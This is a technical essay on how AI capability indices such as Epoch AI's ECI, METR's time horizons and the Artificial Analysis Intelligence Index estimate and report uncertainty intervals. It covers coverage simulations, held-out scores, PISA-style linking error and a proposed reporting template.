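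In September, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on its index, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. That score is above the historical line but roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview. The interval is 10.8 points wide, or about eight months of progress at the older rate. If it comes from the same kind of subsets, doubling its width gives a range from about 154 to 176. A later assessment by METR, as summarised by Globaia, put the benchmark trend higher than Anthropic did, mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

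## Testing the intervals, and what they leave out

We doubled the interval for Claude Mythos 5.1 because the method seemed to make it too narrow, but doubling is only a rough correction. An analyst can test the intervals directly by simulating data with known positions, predicting scores left out of the fit, or comparing an old edition of the index with a later one.

### Simulating data with known positions

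Nobody knows a real model's true position, but an analyst can invent data for which the true positions are known and count how often the intervals contain them. For an index like the ECI, this coverage simulation has five steps:

1. Take the positions, difficulties, slopes and noise levels from one posterior draw and treat them as the truth.
2. Generate a score for every cell that is filled in the real score matrix, and leave the other cells empty.
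3. Run the whole published procedure on these scores, including the admission rule and the anchors, and record every model's 90% interval.
4. Put the true positions on the same anchors and check which intervals contain them.
5. Repeat this several hundred times and calculate each model's coverage.

With 400 repetitions, a coverage of 90% for one model has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. An average over all models can hide failures. If half the models have 98% coverage and half have 82%, the average is exactly 90%. It is better to report coverage separately for models with few scores and for models far from the anchors. The test also takes a lot of computing. Running a bootstrap with 500 replicates on each of 400 simulated data sets requires 200,000 fits, which take about a week on one processor at three seconds per fit.

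Step 2 matters because the gaps in a real matrix are not random. Ho and colleagues' acceleration simulations assigned each model seven or eight randomly chosen benchmarks, then kept only scores between 5% and 95%. Real matrices also contain models with four scores and few links to the rest, and those models' intervals are the most likely to fail.

The noise in the simulated scores matters even more. If the scores scatter independently around the curve, as the fit assumes, the test mainly checks that the calculation is correct. But if the errors on a model's eight benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the true standard error is 1.8 times the one the fit reports, and the nominal 90% intervals cover the true position only 65% of the time. An analyst should therefore also simulate data that break the fit's assumptions, for instance by giving some models a coding skill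 that raises all their coding scores.

Existing coverage studies are only partly reassuring. Chen and colleagues found close to 95% coverage in a half-empty matrix, but each of their test-takers answered 100 questions. Padgett (2022) simulated 500 or 2,500 people answering 5, 10 or 20 questions and fitted a Bayesian factor model, which is closely related to item response models. The 95% intervals for the loadings, which correspond to benchmark slopes, covered the true value only 43% to 92% of the time.

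With 20 questions and five answer categories, increasing the sample from 500 to 2,500 people reduced coverage for the loadings from 84% to 43% and the average interval width from 0.54 to 0.23. A constant error of about 0.13 in the loadings would produce nearly the same two coverage figures, because extra data narrows the interval around the wrong value. In the same fits, intervals for a set of parameters describing response times had 90% to 98% coverage, so good coverage for one kind of parameter is weak evidence of good coverage for another.

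Padgett did not vary the share of empty cells. Neither study tested anything close to a matrix in which most cells are empty and many models have fewer than ten scores, so anyone building an index needs to run the simulation on their own matrix.

### Predicting hidden scores

To test whether real scores behave as the fit assumes, which a simulation cannot show, the analyst hides some of them, say a tenth, refits the scale and calculates a predictive distribution for each hidden score. The analyst then finds where each hidden score falls in its distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If the predictions are well calibrated, about a tenth of the hidden scores will fall in each tenth of this range. Too many near 0 and 1 mean the predictive intervals are too narrow, and too many near 0.5 mean they are too wide.

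When the four-axis version of the ECI was tested this way, too many scores fell near the centre of their predictive distributions, and its developers concluded that the predictive intervals were wider than the data required. They describe placing each observed score in its distribution but don't mention holding any out for this test. If the model had already been fitted to these scores, some crowding in the centre is expected, because fitting moves the predictions towards them. With one parameter for every five scores, roughly as in the Rosetta Stone data, a correct 90% predictive interval would contain about 95% of the scores used in the fit.

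Even a proper test with hidden scores checks only the intervals for predicted scores, so it can miss errors in the intervals for models' positions. Suppose the fit reports a standard error of 0.67 ECI points for a model's position, but the real one is twice as large. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a score near 50%, 0.67 ECI points correspond to 3.5 percentage points of score, while the noise around the curve has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Because the noise is so much larger, 90% predictive intervals would still contain 85% of hidden scores, even though the 90% intervals for the position would contain the true value only 59% of the time.

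The choice of scores to hide also affects the result. If we hide a model's ARC-AGI-2 score but keep its ARC-AGI-1 score, the prediction will look better than it would for an unfamiliar kind of test. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) avoids this by leaving out whole families of similar tasks. On a linked scale, the analyst could hide all of a model's scores in one category, such as coding.

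### Comparing an old edition with a later one

Models' positions change between editions of an index because later editions include new scores. Llama 2-70B, for example, went from 116.8 in an early fit to 113.6 in a later one. Checking whether about 90% of the new positions fall inside the old 90% intervals is much too easy a test of those intervals, because the two editions share most of their data.

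Suppose a model has eight equally informative scores and a standard error of 1.8 points, and four new scores reduce the standard error to 1.47. If the new estimate also uses all the old scores, the change between editions should have a standard deviation of about √(1.8² − 1.47²) = 1.04 points. The old 90% interval is ±3.0 points, so it should contain the new estimate more than 99% of the time. If only 90% of such models stay inside their old intervals, their positions are moving about 1.7 times as much as they should.

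Large changes between editions can therefore reveal intervals that are too narrow, but small changes do not show that the intervals are right, since both editions may share the same mistake. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and uses estimates for the rest. If people consistently overestimate or underestimate how long such tasks take, adding more of them will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

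### Choices that one fit takes for granted

An interval from a single fit also assumes that its curve, its list of benchmarks and its rules for selecting data are right. To see how much these choices matter, an analyst has to change them and refit. Ho and colleagues did this for several of theirs:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Other benchmarks, or two models, as anchors | Very small changes in positions |
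| Minimum of three benchmarks per model instead of four | Similar positions, but more outliers |
| Clipped straight line instead of a logistic curve | Mean squared error in cross-validation of 0.0095 instead of 0.0098 |
| Data from before 2023 added | Trend slope of 0.42 units a year instead of 0.55 |
| Benchmarks that developers report, compared with others | Positions 0.12 units higher on average |

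The result for anchors is the least informative, because new anchors (penalty aside) only shift and rescale the positions, however wrong those are.

The clipped line rises steadily from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. It predicted hidden scores about as well as the logistic curve, but it can imply different positions. If the line is as steep as ARC-AGI's logistic curve is at its midpoint, a score of 60% puts a model 1.9 ECI points above a model with 50% under either shape. A score of 95% puts it 14 points above on the logistic curve but 8.6 on the line. A line fitted to the whole curve would be less steep, so the real difference is probably smaller. An interval based on the logistic curve leaves out uncertainty about the curve's shape, which matters most for models close to the top of their benchmarks.

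Adding about 100 scores from before 2023 barely changed the newer models' estimated positions. GPT-4 went from 1.60 to 1.62 units and GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.61. But the 95% interval for the trend slope went from 0.45–0.67 to 0.37–0.46, and the two ranges hardly overlap. Neither interval accounts for the choice of starting date.

**Which benchmarks are included.** Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It leaves out leaderboards based on Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena, because the ECI needs scores between 0 and 1. Random subsets of the benchmarks show how much the results depend on individual tests, but they still lack the kinds of evidence that these rules exclude.

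On a one-dimensional scale, a specialised model's position depends on the mix of benchmarks. If a model is 6 ECI points better at coding than at everything else, raising the weight of coding from 20% to 40% moves it up 1.2 points. PISA handles a similar problem by giving a question its own difficulty in a country where the common curve fits poorly, but the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) requires at least 250 pupils' answers to estimate that difficulty. An AI developer may have only a handful of models with scores on a given benchmark, so estimates of a separate difficulty for each developer would be very uncertain.

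Epoch uses each model's highest score across settings, which luck tends to push upward. The four-axis model avoids this bias by using a separate score for each setting. If three settings are equally good and each score has 3 points of random error, the best of the three is 2.5 points too high on average, or about 0.5 ECI points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope. This bias occurs on every benchmark, so adding benchmarks does not average it out. Models that developers or evaluators ran in more settings have an advantage.

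**Selective reporting.** Suppose a developer runs eight benchmarks like ARC-AGI and publishes only the four on which its model did best relative to the fitted curve. The model's estimated position will be about 1.4 ECI points too high on average, even though the fit's standard error is only about 0.95. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and reduces it by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad.

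If every developer trains equally effectively on tasks like a benchmark's, the benchmark looks easier and the distances between models barely change. Training distorts those distances when some models, or all the newest ones, gain more from it than others.

The comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks is a test for both of these last two problems. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as reported if any of eight developers had ever published a result on it. The difference was not significant, but the test was weak. Its average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of about 0.1 units if the test was two-sided, in which case it would miss a real advantage of 4 ECI points more often than not. The test also averages over models, so it could miss a single developer that had trained heavily for the benchmarks.

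### METR's study of its own assumptions

METR also uses a logistic curve to estimate time horizons, with the logarithm of a task's length in place of a benchmark's difficulty. On 3 March 2026, METR removed a penalty it had mistakenly included in its fit. The penalty had made the curves slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results, including the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

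| Change | 50% horizon of recent models | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty removed | Down by up to 20% | Generally up |
| Other curves | Down by up to 35% | Up by as much as 100% |
| Private tasks only | Mostly within 5–10%, but down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 | Often down |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | Down 10–15% | Smaller effect |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | Down about 30% (0–60% is possible) | Up about 20% (0–50% is possible) |

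The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. Fitting the curve to those failures flattens all of it, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR showed this by refitting the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. On the ECI, careless mistakes by strong models on an easy benchmark could similarly make that benchmark's slope look too shallow.

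A logistic curve with the same slope for all models best predicted results on hidden tasks, but several other methods did almost as well, so the test did not settle which curve to use. For Claude Opus 4.6, the methods METR tried gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon.

The correction for errors in task lengths uses SIMEX. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. METR then added more error of the same kind to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the standard estimate from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and to 5 hours 20 minutes with private tasks only. METR warns against relying on these figures because adding error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the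 horizon.

METR says that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside its published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. It considers the selection of tasks, which those intervals cover, to be the largest source of uncertainty. Both points are fair, but nearly all the changes lower the 50% horizon. From an interval centred on 12 hours, a reader would infer that 8 hours and 18 hours are about equally plausible, whereas 8 hours looks considerably more likely from METR's own tests. Widening the interval would not fix this, so publishing the alternative estimates next to the main one would be more useful.

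### PISA's linking error

School surveys have a standard way to add one kind of modelling uncertainty to comparisons over time. The OECD runs PISA, a test of 15-year-olds, every few years. It requires rounds to have enough questions in common, and those questions must keep their measurement properties. When PISA's methods change, the OECD adds a linking error to the uncertainty of every trend instead of recalculating the old results.

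The OECD calculates this error from the results of an earlier round under two calibrations. One is the original, and the other also uses data from later rounds. After matching the two scales, it takes the difference Δ_g between the two means for each country g. With G countries, the linking error is

LE = √(Σ Δ_g² / G)

The pupils and their answers are the same in both calibrations, so the differences reflect only the change in scaling. The standard error of a country's change between two rounds is then

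SE(change) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + LE²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ cover the sampling of pupils and the measurement error in each round. For example, if both are 2.5 points and the linking error is 2, the total is 4.1 points instead of 3.5. A rise of 7.5 points would be significant at the 95% level without the linking error but not with it.

A few countries with unusually large differences could dominate the first formula, so in practice PISA uses a robust statistic, S_n. To calculate it, PISA finds the median distance between each country's difference and those of the other countries, takes the median of these medians, and multiplies it by 1.1926.

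Monseur and Berezner describe how TIMSS and PIRLS, two other international school surveys, left out the linking error and used only the errors of the two results being compared. *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS* notes that a linking error applies only to comparisons between rounds, not between countries in the same round.

PISA's current formula is also disputed. Until 2012, its linking error measured how much a trend depended on the choice of common questions. If the difficulties of L common questions shifted between rounds with a standard deviation of s, this error was s/√L. *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (2024) concludes that the current formula captures other uncertainties, including errors in the statistical model, and does not generalise the older one. A survey could therefore report a small linking error under one definition and a large one under the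 other.

### Could an AI index publish a linking error?

An index could apply the same formula to models instead of countries. For each model in an old edition, the analyst would calculate its position twice from its old scores, once with the old edition's difficulties and slopes and once with the new edition's. Suppose seven models' positions move by −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 3.0 ECI points. The ordinary formula gives a linking error of 1.2 points, and S_n gives 0.6.

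Suppose one model scored 160 in the June edition and another scored 163 in September, both with a standard error of 1.8. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points without a linking error, 2.6 with the robust linking error and 2.8 with the ordinary one. The linking error has a modest effect because the models' positions are already uncertain.

Many comparisons would not need a linking error, because Epoch recalculates every position in each edition and a reader can take both numbers from the newest one. The linking error matters to anyone who relies on a number from an old edition, such as a regulator that has written an ECI of 160 into a rule.

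PISA's formula would also need changes, because it assumes that the differences between calibrations average out to zero. That holds for PISA because the OECD matches the two scales first. On the ECI, a shift shared by a group of models is often the most important change, and matching the averages would remove part of it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, both gained about 1.5 points between June and September. The ECI's two anchors never move, while models far above them can move a lot, so a single linking error would be too large near the anchors and too small at the top. An index should use separate linking errors for different parts of the scale. The robust version of the formula is a poor choice here, because the one model that moves 3 points may be the new leader.

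A linking error does not capture mistakes that both calibrations share, such as the wrong curve or a missing dimension. It could also miss the effect of training on tasks like the benchmark's, which breaks the OECD's condition that common questions keep their measurement properties. Checking for this effect requires questions that developers have not seen. METR compared results on all its tasks with results on the private ones, which make up about 85% of its suite. Most models' 50% horizons barely changed, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. METR attributes this drop to the model's high scores on a few public optimisation tasks and considers those scores legitimate. Even with private tasks, it is hard to tell whether a model was trained for a test or is good at that kind of work.

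## What published indices report, and why many give no interval

Publishers of capability indices differ widely in how much of this uncertainty they report. Epoch AI gives nearly every model a 90% interval, but what the interval means has changed more than once, and headlines usually omit it. Artificial Analysis is a benchmarking company whose Intelligence Index is a common alternative to the ECI. It lists the index's weights and question counts, but no interval beside them.

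### How Epoch's intervals changed

Epoch launched the ECI in October 2025. In December, Ho and colleagues put error bars on their chart, based on a 5% rise in the loss, but gave no confidence level. Their table of 17 notable models has no error bars and gives positions to three significant figures, which corresponds to steps of about a quarter of an ECI point.

Epoch's data on models up to December 2025 already had an interval for each model. A later file, which Epoch AI published with an analysis of GPT-4's time at the top, includes models released up to at least mid-June 2026. Its intervals differ a lot from those in Epoch AI's data of 1 September:

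| Model | Interval in the earlier file | Width | Interval in September | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 144.4–153.0 | 8.6 | 145.3–148.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 147.3–156.3 | 9.0 | none (anchor) | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 147.2–156.2 | 9.0 | 148.6–150.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 158.4–170.3 | 11.9 | 159.0–164.9 | 5.9 |

GPT-5 is at exactly 150 in both files, but it has an interval in the earlier one, so Epoch must not have reset it to 150 in every refit for that file. GPT-5.1's position hardly moved between the files (from 149.8 to 149.6), but its interval shrank to a quarter of its old width. The change in anchoring probably explains most of the narrowing, since resetting GPT-5 to 150 in every refit also cancels the errors that GPT-5.1 shares with it. A reader who didn't know about the change would conclude that new tests had made the estimate of GPT-5.1's position four times as precise.

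The September intervals come from 500 bootstrap refits. Epoch AI's report on the Bayesian model is dated 4 November 2026, and by the end of that month the organization's methodology described 90% credible intervals.

Epoch AI still uses the bootstrap for its separate indices of mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it resamples each model's scores ten times within every posterior draw from the main index, which typically gives 10,000 refits. The cybersecurity index adds 34 benchmarks and uses 2,000 refits.

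A model can get a score in a domain from only two benchmarks. When it has just two, each resample contains either both of them or one of them twice, so the interval runs roughly between the positions the two benchmarks imply. If their errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the true value lies between those positions only half the time. Uncertainty in difficulties and slopes widens the interval somewhat, but a nominal 90% interval could still contain the true value little more than half the time.

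### Current practice

The table compares the main publishers. LMArena measures capability by votes and METR by task length, so their scales are not linked the way the ECI is.

| Index | Interval | Method | Errors covered | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 90% credible | Bayesian hierarchical fit | Scatter of scores around the curve, benchmark parameters, anchors | Code; ends of the intervals, but no draws in the data files |
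| Epoch's domain indices | 90% | Posterior draws plus bootstrap | The same, plus which of a domain's benchmarks a model took | Scores for the cybersecurity index |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | None beside the index's weights | Weighted average of nine evaluations | – | Weights, repeats and prompts; some tests are private |
| Anthropic's ECI | Error bars in April 2026, 95% in September | Refits on a random 80% of benchmarks (April) | Choice of benchmarks, with bars about half as long as they should be | Charts and selected values; most benchmarks are internal |
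| LMArena | 95% | Bootstrap at first, then the sandwich estimator | Which votes users happened to cast | Code and samples of the votes |
| METR's time horizons | 95% | Three-level bootstrap | Task families, tasks and runs | Code and results |

Their different confidence levels alone make these intervals hard to compare. Epoch AI also uses a third level on its single-benchmark charts, which show one standard error either side of the score. These bars are roughly 68% intervals, and 90% intervals would be 1.6 times as long.

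### What an interval for Artificial Analysis would look like

The Intelligence Index needs no linking, because all models take the same evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the weight w, the number of questions n and the number of runs K for each evaluation in version 5.0.1, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error. As in Miller's example, we assume that a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance of the index is then

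Var(index) = Σ w² (1/12 + 1/(6K)) / n

The first term in the brackets comes from the choice of questions and the second from differences between runs. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, has a different kind of score, so we leave it out of the sum.

If the questions are fixed, only the second term counts, so the standard error is 0.7 index points and the 90% interval is ±1.1. If the questions are a sample, the standard error is 1.1 points and the interval is ±1.9. A margin of error based on reruns alone would be about 60% as wide as one that also covered the choice of questions.

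Artificial Analysis runs four of the nine evaluations only once, and those four make up 45% of the weight. This hardly matters for three of them, which have between 657 and 3,000 questions and together contribute only 7% of the run-to-run variance in the calculation above. The fourth, AA-Briefcase, has 91 tasks and a weight of 15%. Its score is an Elo rating, and an error of 100 Elo points would move the index by 0.75 points. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so later comparisons cannot correct such an error.

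Neither interval covers errors made by the language models that grade many of the answers. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several older graders with a single newer one. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than twice the ±1.1 expected from reruns. This comparison is approximate because the grader change was made on an earlier version of the index. Reruns could not have revealed the problem, because the same graders would have marked every run.

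### Intervals that don't reach the headline

The headline finding of Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-4 is that the model led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The data file includes an interval for each model's position, but the headline finding gives no interval for the length of GPT-4's lead.

The length of GPT-4's lead depends on small differences in score. In the September data, GPT-4 Turbo is 0.2 points below GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus, which ended the lead in February 2024, is 0.3 points above it. If we put GPT-4 at the top of its interval (130.1) and leave the other models where they are, its lead lasts 18 months, until OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024. If we put it at the bottom (120.8), an updated GPT-4 overtakes it after three months and Anthropic's Claude Instant after five. This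 range overstates the uncertainty, because an error in GPT-4's position would probably affect the models around it too. Still, the interval for the length of the lead would have been wide, and it would have been easy to calculate from the refits.

The summary of Epoch AI's September trend analysis gives growth rates of 14 and 6 points a year without intervals, although the method notes explain how Epoch calculated a 90% interval for each. Epoch had earlier estimated growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024, with only a verbal warning about the oldest data. The warning helps a little, but readers can't tell from it whether the true rate could be 7 or even 4 points a year.

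### Why publishers leave intervals out

Epoch describes several limits of its data, such as mixed sources and possible cherry-picking, but doesn't present them as reasons to omit an interval. The explanations below are therefore mostly inferences from how the indices work.

**Only average scores are available.** An analyst can't resample questions, but can still compute an interval from the scatter of the averages around the fitted curve. *A benchmark is a sensor* and Epoch's own fit both estimate the noise this way. The estimate also includes variation from differences in setup, which question-level data from a single run would not show.

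**Runs are not repeated.** However, one run per question is enough to estimate the total error, as an earlier section explained. Epoch repeats its own tests, with 16 runs for most models on GPQA Diamond and OTIS Mock AIME, but it can't repeat the tests behind scores it takes from elsewhere.

**Scores come from mixed sources.** This is a more serious problem, since a developer's own figure may be too high, and a consistent advantage isn't random noise. An analyst could give scores from outside Epoch their own noise level and estimate how much higher they are on average, using models that both the developer and Epoch have tested. For example, if outside scores scatter by 12 percentage points and Epoch's own by 8, four outside scores contain less information than two of Epoch's, a difference readers can't see if the interval is left out.

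**Fitting the scale once takes much less computation than testing the models.** At three seconds per least-squares fit, 500 bootstrap refits take 25 minutes on one processor. Bayesian sampling can take longer, but a publisher needs to do it only once per edition. By contrast, Artificial Analysis needs 6,252 attempts to score one model, according to the counts in its methodology, and a single AA-Briefcase attempt can take up to 500 steps.

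Epoch's own practice is the best counterexample to these four explanations. It publishes intervals even though its scores are mostly averages from mixed sources, many of them without repeats.

**Publishers disagree about what the interval should cover.** The Artificial Analysis figures above, ±1.1 and ±1.9, are both correct, but they cover different sources of uncertainty. When a publisher prints no interval, readers have to guess both figures. It would be better to choose the interval that fits the claim readers are most likely to make, and to state that choice next to the number. For a general index, this means treating questions and benchmarks as samples.

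Wide intervals make a ranking less clear. No publisher discussed here gives this as its reason for omitting them, but the incentive is obvious, since an index attracts attention by naming a leader. Yet the leader can change between editions. Claude Fable 5 is ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in the September data, but 0.3 points behind it (161.0 to 161.3) in the file with the GPT-4 analysis.

An index can still rank models when the data only weakly support the order. If it also gave each model's probability of being first, readers would see that the top four are close and the rest are clearly behind.

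Epoch AI says that fixing the anchors of its scale at 130 and 150 balances communicating uncertainty with providing detail, presumably so that a whole-number score does not look too exact. But readers could still take a score of 162 to be accurate to within half a point, while Claude Fable 5's 90% interval extends about three points either way. Epoch AI's FAQ, which dates from the launch, gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, the whole interval spans more than one doubling.

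### When a narrow interval is worse than none

Suppose the true standard error of a model's score is 1.8 points, but the publisher counts only run-to-run noise, which has a standard error of 0.5. The published 90% interval would be ±0.8 points and would contain the true value only 35% of the time. Readers given a bare score might still remember that benchmarks are noisy, but those given ±0.8 have reason to think the publisher has already accounted for the noise, and will treat a three-point gap as established.

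An interval that leaves out some errors can still be useful, because it gives a lower limit on the uncertainty and can show that a difference is too small to rely on. We estimated a rerun error of 0.7 points for the Intelligence Index, which gives the gap between two models a 90% interval of ±1.6 points. If two models are one point apart, another run of the same questions could easily reverse their order, and including the missing errors would generally make that order even less certain. Without any interval, readers may take the one-point lead as real.

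Whether the narrow interval does more harm than good depends mainly on its label. A careful reader can use "±0.8, reruns of the same questions only", but "margin of error ±0.8" encourages the mistake above. For an index that people read as a measure of general capability, an unlabelled interval that covers only reruns seems worse than none, because it falsely supports the very claims people want to make.

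### A reporting template

A short table next to each published number would prevent most of these problems. This example covers Claude Fable 5 and the trend for reasoning models, with figures from the September data and the calculations in earlier sections.

| | Position of Claude Fable 5 | Trend slope of reasoning frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 162.5 | 14.2 points a year |
| Interval and level | 159.3–165.8, 90% | About 11.4–17.0, 90% |
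| Anchors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 130, GPT-5 = 150 | The same; an error in the distance between them changes the slope |
| Number of benchmarks | 59 in the index; the file does not give the number this model took | 59 in the index; 13 record-setting models |
| Errors covered | Variation across 500 bootstrap refits, including the anchors' errors; Epoch does not state what it resampled | The same variation, plus the scatter of models around the line |
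| Errors left out | Shape of the curve, selective reporting, training for benchmarks, untested kinds of work | The same where they change over time, plus the choice of start date and of a straight line |
| Probability of leading | 41% to 74%, depending on how strongly the top four models' errors correlate | Over 99% that the slope is steeper than for non-reasoning models, if the two errors are independent and normal |
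| Data edition | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Link to the draws | None in the data file | None in the data file |

Training for benchmarks may not affect all models equally. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of proprietary models. If so, the index understates the gap between the two groups, and its intervals could be too high for open models and too low for proprietary ones.

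Two of the gaps in the template would be easy to fill. Epoch could add the number of benchmarks per model as a column in a file it already publishes. Publishing the draws would let anyone replace the range of 41% to 74% with a single probability. The 500 refits of 264 models contain 132,000 positions, which would take up less than a megabyte as plain text. The 4,000 posterior draws of the current fit would take up about seven megabytes.
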